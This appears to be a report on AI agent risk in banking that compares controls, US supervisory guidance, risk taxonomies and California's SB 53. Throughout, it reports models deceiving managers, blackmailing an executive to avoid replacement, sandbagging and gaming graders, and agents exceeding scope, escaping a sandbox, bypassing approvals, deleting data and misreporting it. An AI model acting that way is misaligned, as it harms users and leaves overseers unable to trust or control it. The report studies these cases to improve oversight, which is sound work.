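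These numbers may not apply directly to a bank's agent, because the versions of o3 had no safety training and OpenAI didn't release them in that form. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. But the result makes it more plausible that a model could perform well in tests because it has learned what testers reward. The unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents may be an example from outside such experiments, if OpenAI is right that they came from training in teamwork.

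A security log would show very little of this, because the model completes its task with the tools it was given. The transcript would show more, since the late version of o3 often wrote openly about the choice it was making, but it wouldn't reveal every case. In other tests of two o3 versions, the models took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but wrote about their graders in only 30 to 32 per cent.

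### Deceptive behaviour in tests

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early demonstration of deceptive behaviour, in which GPT-4 managed investments for an imaginary trading firm. The model learned that the firm was doing badly and needed a good quarter. It then received a tip about a coming merger, but knew that management would not allow it to use the tip.

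GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When it had to explain the trade to its manager, it nearly always gave a reason other than the tip, such as market trends, although nobody had told it to lie. It used the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

If a real trading agent did this, the security log would record a trade of a permitted size from a permitted account, followed by an ordinary report. The tip would be in the transcript, where a compliance officer would recognise it immediately but a security analyst looking for intruders might overlook it.

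Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as agents at another fictional company. In the best-known scenario, an agent managing the company's e-mail learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the agent that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

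The agent needed only permission to read and send e-mail to carry out the blackmail. In another scenario, some models sent confidential documents to a competitor. Software that looks for leaks might have caught those messages, but probably not the blackmail.

### Are the scenarios too artificial?

Critics say that such tests reveal more about the scenario than about the model. Anthropic had given the agent information about the executive's affair alongside his plan to replace it, and left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. The company acknowledged this, and said it knew of no case of such blackmail in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test.

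*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) summarises the broader criticisms of these experiments. Models may notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour. The scenarios can be unrealistic or invite a model to play a villain, and some experiments produce striking anecdotes without testing a hypothesis. The experiments may also show that a model can deceive people but not that it tends to, and they do not show how often this happens in real use.

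These objections are convincing about the percentages. A rate of 96 per cent in one contrived office scenario can't be used to estimate how many real agents will blackmail anyone. But evidence has since come from work that was not designed to provoke deception.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched 183,420 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to pursue a goal its user didn't want, hide something, or both. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Wider use of agents may also have contributed. Some screenshots may be fake, and people can post only the deceptions they notice.

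METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests meant to elicit such behaviour. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of the cases combine deception with overreach, which means knowingly going beyond the task. Deception includes lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that make discovery less likely (METR, 2026). In five cases, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

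Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A supervisor who saw only the result would have had no reason to question it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in July 2026 while testing what models could do with internet access and without their developers' cyber safety filters. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures.

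Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had set up some of its instructions wrongly, and also emphasises the deception involved. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. This partly answers the complaint about artificial dilemmas, although a hacking test is still very different from routine work such as processing refunds.

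### Do the same controls work for every cause?

The case for keeping agents under cyber risk rests largely on controls that work whatever the cause of the harm. The table tests three such controls on four failures:

| Failure | Limited permissions | Backups | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database | Prevent it, if the agent cannot reach live data | Restore the data, but not the lost hours | Prevents it, if the software enforces it |
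| An agent pays small suppliers late | Little help, as each payment is allowed | No help | Helps only if the approver checks due dates |
| An agent trades on inside information and hides the reason | Limit the size of the trade | No help | Helps only if the approver doubts the stated reason |
| An agent tells customers they have no right to a refund | No help, as sending messages is its job | No help | Helps only if the approver reads the messages and knows the rules |

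The argument is largely right for deletions. Lemkin restored the data with a rollback, and Railway recovered PocketOS's database. Neither deletion could have happened if the agents had lacked access to live data. These fixes don't require understanding the agents' goals, and they would also help against a hacker.

But a control has to work even if the agent tries to ignore or get round it. Lemkin's agent was supposed to show its changes first, but that approval step was only an instruction. Amazon had a real approval step, a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. According to Wang and colleagues, its coding agent Kiro had inherited an engineer's extensive access while fixing a bug, and bypassed the rule. One of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Amazon has blamed misconfigured access rather than the AI. That may well be fair, and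 it supports the case for better permissions.

False statements are a harder problem because they can weaken the other controls. If Lemkin had believed the Replit agent, he might never have tried the rollback, and a working backup would have been useless. An approval step has the same weakness when the approver relies on the agent's description. At the imaginary trading firm, a manager who had to approve the purchase would have seen a plausible explanation based on market trends and would probably have approved it.

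People also get worse at checking a system that is usually right. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny. A clerk who has approved 500 correct payments, for example, may not look closely at the next one. Wang and colleagues argue that approval steps and lower autonomy would each have missed some of the failures in their collection.

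In October, Mills (2026) reported in a later *Scoop* that outside AI agents were operating inside customers' accounts at large American banks. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password. Because the login was valid either way, many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for what the agent then did. Morgan Stanley, however, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

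Most of the banks let, or plan to let, such agents view accounts but not move money. This limit is sensible because it stops an agent from emptying an account, whatever the reason. But a read-only agent could still tell its user that a bill has been paid when it hasn't. The user might then miss the payment, and the bank's log would record only that someone had viewed the account.

It is hard to say how often the standard controls succeed. Kumar and colleagues found no information about the outcome of controls for 390 of their 487 records. Incidents that a backup fixes in five minutes are also unlikely to become public, so incident collections probably make controls look worse than they are.

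Monitoring transcripts is a more promising answer to false statements, and a security team could do it. In the 44 cases METR studied, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But someone did catch most of these cases, and METR says it can't rule out worse ones that companies missed or didn't disclose. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, also warns that when an agent does something unexpected to achieve its assigned goal, a bank may struggle to spot the resulting weaknesses in real time.

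Someone who knows the subject can also check a random sample of the agent's work against other records. Suppose the refund agent sends thousands of messages a day and 1 per cent of them are false. The chance that a sample of n messages contains at least one false one is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which gives 63 per cent for 100 messages and 95 per cent for 300. An employee in customer service could read 300 short messages in a day or two. The calculation assumes that the employee recognises a false message on sight, which will often mean looking up the customer's purchase as well as the refund rules.

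## How United States bank supervisors classified AI agents in 2026

American banks have long employed specialists who check whether software gives the right answers. For 15 years these specialists followed guidance on model risk that mostly covered mistakes and misuse and included little about break-ins. In April 2026 bank supervisors rewrote the guidance and left AI agents out of it. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate document on AI that told them not to treat AI as its own risk category.

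### The 2011 model risk guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the original guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few people had challenged the results.

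The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A program that reads a loan application and estimates a 3 per cent chance of default is a model. It can cause harm if it contains a mistake or if people use it for the wrong purpose, such as when a bank builds it on data about salaried borrowers and then applies it to the self-employed.

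A bank that followed the guidance would enter this program in an inventory of models. *Model Risk Governance* (Osterrieder, 2025), a set of course slides, lists such an inventory alongside risk tiers and control of changes. Staff who had not built the program would validate it by examining its theory and data, comparing its estimates with what happened to real borrowers, and testing it with extreme inputs and unusual market conditions. Once the program was in use, the bank would keep monitoring its results.

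The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. According to the FDIC text, such people need an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and the influence to have them fixed. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer lacked the influence to have faults fixed.

All of these steps work without an attacker, and some are well suited to behavioural failures. The FDIC text warns in particular about a model "used outside the environment for which it was designed", which is roughly the condition that reveals goal misgeneralisation. A validator who tested the hypothetical payments agent on invoices unlike those in its training data might have discovered that it pays the largest invoices first.

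The FDIC text also warns that people seldom challenge a result that benefits them, and may think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds saves the bank money, so its managers may be slow to question it.

But the guidance was never a perfect fit for AI agents. It covered a method only if its output was quantitative, such as a chance of default. A message to a customer isn't quantitative, so a strict reader could have argued that the guidance didn't cover the refund agent, although a footnote said that banks should control other methods rigorously too. Testing is also less informative if a system changes its behaviour according to what it expects a grader to reward, as OpenAI's o3 did in experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

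The guidance did not prevent every loss of the kind it described. Osterrieder's example of model risk is the 2012 "London Whale" affair at JPMorgan, in which traders changed a model so that it reported less risk. The guidance had come out a year earlier.

### The April 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors replaced the guidance. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but it is narrower and more flexible:

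| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies certain theories to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory are out |
| Harm | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks it mainly concerns | In the FDIC's version, those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
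| Inventory | Part of the framework | "Common industry practice" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

An agent that cheats customers may raise a bank's profits for years before it costs the bank anything, as mis-sold insurance did in Britain. The new definition of harm, in the second row, makes it easier for a bank to leave such misconduct out of model risk until it has to pay a fine.

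The supervisors explained the exclusion of agents in one sentence of a footnote, calling generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving". They added in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide how it controls any tool the guidance doesn't cover. So they did not declare agents safe or free of oversight. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that other risk-management and governance practices should support the adoption of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to confront the risks.

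The exclusion was defensible. The American Banker article criticises it but accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing down thoughtful projects. The article objects that the supervisors removed one framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and limits on acceptable performance. Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign when several agents pass work to one another, and the new guidance doesn't help banks assign it.

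Suppose the bank replaces the program that estimates a borrower's chance of default with an agent that reads the application, asks the customer questions and makes the loan. Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers the old program but not the agent, even though the agent can do more damage. The bank may still ask the same validators to test the agent, and a careful bank would, but the manager who has to decide can no longer cite the guidance as a reason to do so.

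The new guidance has less force than the old, even for ordinary models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The old guidance was also formally voluntary, but the American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that it was a rule.

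The bulletin also announced a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. Nearly three months later, on 9 July, the consultancy CRA's note for banks, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned. The OCC published its document for examiners four months after that.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

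The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, announced the framework on 4 November. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for everything that American law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and growing capabilities. The term therefore covers even a fairly simple customer service agent, which is misleading to anyone who knows it from debates about machines far more intelligent than people.

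The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two of the components appear in two pillars:

| Pillar | What it is about | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is not fit for purpose | Risk classification |
| Control | How to prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human approval or supervision; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
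| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Governance; human approval or supervision; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Testing; documentation; outside suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

The OCC's framework reuses much of the old model guidance in another form. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes a complete inventory of AI uses, named owners, and monitoring for rare but harmful events as well as average performance. It also reports that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for agents, when adapted to systems that change often and can give different answers to the same question.

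According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which creates no enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster, which wrote to its clients about the framework, thinks banks can still learn from it what an examiner might ask.

### Ranking agents by what they could do

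The OCC suggests that a bank rank its uses of AI less by technical sophistication than by their potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the AI, and how closely people supervise it. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers and how wide the agent's permissions are.

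Unlike Rozen's score, this approach would rank a payments agent on a closed network fairly high, because the agent can send money that the bank may not get back. The refund agent's rank is less certain. It can't move money, so a bank that considers only its own losses might rank it low, but a bank that also considers customers would not.

Ranking agents by consequences also depends on knowing what each agent can access. PocketOS misunderstood what its token allowed, so it would probably have given a low rank to an agent that could delete its live database.

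### Wrong goals, deception and unsafe actions

Of the three kinds of failure, the OCC's executive summary names only unsafe actions. They come under the control pillar, which has six components. Human approval is probably the most direct of these, if the software enforces it. Cybersecurity also helps, since Morrison Foerster reports that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", the places where an attacker could get in. The bank would then limit permissions to guard against hackers, which would also leave the agent with less to delete by mistake.

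The summary doesn't mention wrong goals, although two of its pillars partly cover them. Under the purpose pillar, a bank may write down what an agent is for, what it is not for and which actions it is allowed to take. This would catch a payments agent that began to trade shares, but not one that pays small suppliers late, because each payment is a permitted action. The risk pillar is more useful because it covers whether an output or action is "fit for purpose". Paying the contractor first and the small suppliers late is not fit for purpose, and neither is sending a false message about refunds. Both cases count even if security hasn't failed, whereas the EU's definition of an ICT incident requires a security failure.

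The executive summary doesn't mention deception either. The nearest idea in Morrison Foerster's outline is the compliance risk that AI's complexity, opacity and speed can make it hard to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules. This is a different problem from an agent giving people a false account. A bank that checks an agent's explanation only for clarity could accept a false one. An examiner could better look for deception under independent challenge and testing, but would have to think to ask whether anyone had compared the agent's reports with other records.

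### The emphasis on cyber attacks

Other statements about AI and banks in 2026 focused more on attackers. The OCC's spring report on risks to banks, as summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), recommended stronger log-in checks and prompt software patches, and warned of state-backed hackers and organised criminals. It also referred to the new model guidance, but that guidance no longer covered agents. A bank manager would therefore have found practical advice on AI-assisted attacks but much less on agents that fail without being attacked.

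In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged supervisors to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports concern that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks. The headline mentions only cyber risks, but the objection applies equally to failures without an attacker. Even with a well-chosen list of 16 components, an examiner who finds that nobody tests what the refund agent tells customers can achieve little unless they can get the bank to respond.

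The November framework is broader than the spring report's advice. Cybersecurity is one of its 16 components, and much of the rest concerns whether a bank can control a system that acts by itself. Morrison Foerster says that, for the more powerful agents, a bank may test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the agent and carry on without it. The component that covers these tests also covers outside agents that customers send into the bank's systems. Many large banks could not tell these agents apart from the customers themselves.

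Under DORA, the risk from a European bank's AI agents has a definite owner, though that owner is likely to think first of security. The OCC leaves American banks free to choose a more suitable owner, but no one may take responsibility if each department assumes that another has it.

### Should AI have its own risk category?

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category". A bank also does not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI (the amount of AI risk its board is willing to accept). The OCC reasons that AI can create or change risks in a bank's existing categories, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and that the bank should manage AI's contribution there.

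A separate category would make someone responsible for counting errors across the whole bank. Suppose the invented bank runs 12 agents in lending, payments and customer service, all built on one supplier's language model. Each department investigates an agent only if it makes more than five serious errors in a month. The supplier updates the model, and every agent starts making four a month. The bank now has 48 serious errors a month with a common cause, but nobody investigates because no agent has exceeded the limit.

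Supervisors had long recognised this problem in ordinary models. In a 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve told banks to manage model risk "both from individual models and in the aggregate", and the 2026 guidance still calls this sound practice. But the OCC's framework states that it implies no requirement to aggregate risk from AI. Not requiring it looks like a mistake, because agents that share a supplier are especially likely to fail together. Morrison Foerster lists concentrations among the things a bank's internal reports may include, so a bank can still aggregate the risk voluntarily.

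On the other hand, an AI category could keep a failure from reaching the people who understand it. An agent that turns down good borrowers creates a lending problem, and one that misleads customers creates a conduct problem. If both go to an AI department, its engineers may not know the lending law or the refund rules, while the lending and customer service managers may decide that the agents are no longer their concern. The security team had the same difficulty with the refund agent's messages.

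The label would also be very broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that supervisors can create blind spots by putting unlike things in one class. Its example is the AAA credit rating, which investors and regulators for a time took to mean low risk for both company debt and complicated bundles of mortgage securities. An "AI" row that held both a drafting assistant and a payments agent would also group unlike things. The warning applies to the OCC's choice too, since "operational risk" is a broad class, and a bank that files its agents there may lose sight of how they differ from other software.

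Some critics of the April guidance don't want a separate category either. Under the American Banker article's proposal, a named person would be accountable for each agent, but legal, procurement, audit, compliance and other existing departments would share the work. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also favours existing examination tools. In the Basel table, a double payment by an agent already falls under execution, so a new AI row would overlap with that category.

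A bank can get the count without moving the losses by using an AI flag like ORX's cyber flag. If the bank also records which model the agent used, a single search finds the 48 errors, and each department keeps its own cases. For most banks, a flag seems better than a separate category, provided that departments investigate closely enough to notice that an agent was involved.

However, a flag in a database doesn't stop anyone from using a faulty model, just as listing sales practices as a risk changed little at Wells Fargo. A bank that relies on flags would need to have one person read them across departments, with the authority to suspend all 12 agents while someone finds out what the update changed.

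## Taxonomies compared on the same five events

An AI flag lets a bank find every loss that involved an agent, but it doesn't record what went wrong. For that the bank needs categories, and several groups have proposed some with AI in mind. Sorting the same five events in each scheme shows how they differ:

- The Binance hijack: hackers used one of the exchange's internal AI tools on their way to stealing $6.3 billion.
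- The OpenAI intrusion: agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.
- The Replit deletion: a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze and wrongly said that a rollback couldn't restore it.
- The concealed trade: GPT-4 bought shares on an inside tip and gave its manager a different reason.
- The late payments: the invented bank's payments agent has learned to pay the largest invoices first, so small suppliers wait.

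The trade took place in an experiment and the late payments are made up, but for this comparison we assume both happened at a real bank.

### Sorting by cause

Researchers at MIT and other institutions have collected 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications of AI risk. Some of these classifications listed causes and others listed dangers or harms, and the researchers found it hard to combine the two. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, therefore sort every risk twice. The first sort describes the cause:

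- Entity: did a decision or action by a human or by an AI system cause the risk?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: did the risk arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has "other" as an answer. The second way of sorting uses seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

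One subdomain covers AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Its description includes reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and deception, so the late payments clearly belong there. Such risks appear in 48 per cent of the documents, while security vulnerabilities in AI systems appear in 37 per cent. So people who list AI risks do consider misbehaviour, but a company that starts from its cyber register may never look at such a list.

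The question about intent is hard to answer because the definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. One would expect an agent that favours large invoices to pay the contractor first, so the late payments are intentional from the agent's side and unintentional from the bank's. The same problem arises with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI calls its models' actions "unintended", yet the agents worked towards the break-in deliberately.

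Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework avoids that question. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems*, from the government's technology agency, divides failures into three kinds:

- Agent failure: the agent performs badly, is unreliable or pursues the wrong goal.
- External manipulation: someone tricks the agent, for example with instructions hidden in an e-mail.
- Tool or resource malfunction: something the agent depends on fails, such as a database that keeps timing out.

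GovTech's example of a wrong goal is a customer service agent that grants every refund without checking, because this raises its "resolution rate". The invented bank's refund agent instead refuses refunds that customers are owed, but for much the same reason.

An entry in GovTech's register must name the part of the system where the risk begins, the kind of failure, and at least one resulting hazard. Four of the nine listed hazards concern security, such as damage to data, and five concern safety, such as discrimination and false information. None of them fits the late payments well, so someone who kept strictly to the list could record the cause but not the result. GovTech describes the list as a guide and not as complete, so it would make sense for a bank to add a hazard that fits.

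The kinds of failure also overlap. GovTech puts a login service that attackers have compromised under tool malfunction, so the Binance hijack could go under either tool malfunction or external manipulation.

### Separating cause, event and impact

*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026), part of a series on operational risk, argues that many AI registers confuse causes with events. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, that instruction is a cause. The event is the unauthorised payment the agent makes, and the impact is the lost money. An incident can have several causes and impacts, but Politano allows it only one main event, so that a bank doesn't count it twice. The OWASP list is a starting point for the causes.

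This separation also helps to assign owners. Engineers and security staff own the causes, the department that uses the agent owns the events, and senior managers and the board decide how much risk to accept. At the invented bank, the head of payments would own the late payments and the engineers would own the training that led to them. The table can't ensure that someone tells the engineers about the suppliers' complaints.

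One of Politano's rules undermines the separation by distinguishing "unauthorized execution" from "autonomous policy violation" according to whether an outsider's input redirected the agent. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details overnight. Staff can see the change at once, but they may need a week to find out whether a hidden instruction caused it, and until then they can't choose between the two events. A single event, such as "agent acted outside its authority", would be better, with any attacker recorded as a cause. Politano's conclusion supports this, since it treats the unauthorised action as the risk regardless of the trigger.

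*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly divides risks into hazard, event and consequence, but for much larger dangers such as biological weapons. Chin avoids the common term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks don't have.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. One of these, competency, would be useful to a bank. It distinguishes harm a model causes by failing at something people want from harm it causes by succeeding at something they don't want. An agent that misreads a digit has failed, and a more capable model would probably fail less often. The trading agent succeeded in hiding its reason, and a more capable model might hide it better. A register that put both under "AI error" would suggest the same remedy for each.

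### Starting from control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. Analysts diagram who or what controls each process, along with the commands and feedback that pass between them. They look for ways each command could lead to a loss, even if every part works and nobody attacks. Chin lists STPA as a technique for risks that don't follow a simple chain of causes.

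A command, or control action, can be unsafe in four ways. The examples concern the payments agent's command to release a payment:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that is needed | The agent never pays a valid invoice |
| The controller gives a command that causes harm | The agent pays the same invoice twice |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays small suppliers after the due date |
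| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps paying instalments after the contract has ended |

The late payments fit the third row exactly, and nobody has to work out the agent's goal to classify them. This is a big advantage for a payments clerk, who can't see that goal but can see when a payment was due.

STPA also covers the people around an agent. The agents at OpenAI sent harmful commands to outside systems, and the staff who responded to the June alert failed to give a needed command, an order to pause the test. Binance's staff cut off the hackers' access too late. At the trading firm, the false explanation was bad feedback, which could have kept the manager from cancelling the trade.

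Because STPA is so thorough, one incident can produce several entries. Analysts mainly use it to examine a system in advance, and it is less suited to counting incidents afterwards.

Agent Reliability Profiles also concern what a bank should know before an agent fails. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, circulated the proposal as a working draft in September. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and the draft is partly a response to the gap that supervisors left when they excluded agents from the model risk guidance. A profile covers one agent as a particular bank has set it up. It describes the agent's limits as

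S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where

- T is the level of autonomy, from T0 for an agent that can only read or make suggestions to T4 for one that acts without approval inside limits that software enforces;
- O is the agent's domain, such as payment exceptions at one bank;
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, chosen from 12 classes that run from reading data to creating other agents;
- C is the set of controls around it, such as permissions, approvals and logs.

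The bank claims that the agent works reliably within these limits, and a test must be able to disprove that claim. At level T2, for example, a person must approve every material action. The bank must show from its logs that people take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes, not just that the software has an approval button. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3. The bank can also plant wrong but harmless proposals, which it blocks before they take effect, and count how many the approvers catch.

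A profile has minimum conditions, called floors, that a high average score cannot offset. For an agent that drafts reports on financial crime, one floor is that it must not invent facts. The payments agent could have a similar floor against false month-end reports. Each profile also names an accountable owner and lists changes that can cancel the profile, such as a new version of the model.

The evidence for a profile can come from the bank's own documents (Level 1), the bank's own tests (Level 2) or an independent assessor's tests (Level 3). Each of the four parts (autonomy, domain, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the lowest applies to the whole profile. A bank that hires an independent assessor to test its permissions but only asserts the rest still has a Level 1 profile.

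But a profile could easily miss the late payments, because the agent is doing permitted work in its own domain and its controls are working. The bank would notice them only if its tests included due dates.

The draft leaves cybersecurity, fairness and consumer compliance to other frameworks, so a set of profiles can't replace a cyber register. The profiles can also miss some risks, such as a fault shared by agents that a bank's staff build on one platform, as 20,000 employees are doing at BNY. The fault would affect all the agents at once but might not appear in any individual profile. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile for the platform.

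### What California requires developers to report

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of very large AI models, so a bank that merely uses an agent has no duty under it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives four kinds of incident:

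- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

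The law is unusual in giving deception its own heading, but the heading covers only deception of the developer. The Replit agent misled a customer and GPT-4 misled its manager, so neither would count. The law also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

In August, a state official told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

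The point about injury is convincing, but the one about evaluations is doubtful. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. The agents' attempts to alter their own records might have counted if they had been aimed at OpenAI's monitoring and had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents meant to mislead people, so the official's conclusion was probably right anyway.

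An earlier version of the law might have covered the intrusion, because losing control would have been enough. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that amendments added the requirement that a loss of control result in death or injury. Like the FSB's 2023 change to its definition of a cyber incident, this requirement excludes near misses.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the law's loss-of-control heading was at least as relevant. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* shows that the state also links to its reporting portal from its Cybersecurity Integration Center's page, but it doesn't show who reads the reports.

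*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general later used a different law, suing OpenAI in November for unfair and unlawful business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials said the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, SB 53 may not have required a report on dozens of these cases because nobody was hurt, even though the law has a category for loss of control.

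OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and evaluate models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One expert suggested that the requirement could also hinder OpenAI's competitors, since such monitoring is expensive.

### The five events in eight schemes

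The table adds the OWASP list and the Basel table to the six alternatives. The author coded the cells using the published definitions, and another person might reasonably code several of them differently.

| Scheme | Binance hijack | OpenAI intrusion | Replit deletion | Concealed trade | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Human, intentional; security or misuse | AI, intent unclear; conflicting goals or multi-agent risk | AI, unintentional; lack of robustness or conflicting goals | AI, intentional; conflicting goals | AI, intent unclear; conflicting goals |
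| GovTech | External manipulation or tool malfunction | Agent failure | Agent failure | Agent failure | Agent failure, but no suitable hazard |
| Politano's events | Unauthorised execution or external fraud | Autonomous policy violation | Autonomous policy violation | Autonomous policy violation | Autonomous policy violation, if the bank has a rule on due dates |
| STPA | Harmful command; access cut off too late | Harmful command; no order to pause | Harmful command | Harmful command; false feedback | Command too late |
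| Reliability Profile | Mostly out of scope | Left its domain and took prohibited actions | A control that existed only as an instruction | A broken rule or floor, if the bank set one | Nothing, unless tests cover due dates |
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable, according to the state | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| OWASP | Identity and privilege abuse, or tool misuse | Rogue agents | Tool misuse or rogue agents | Rogue agents or trust exploitation | Rogue agents |
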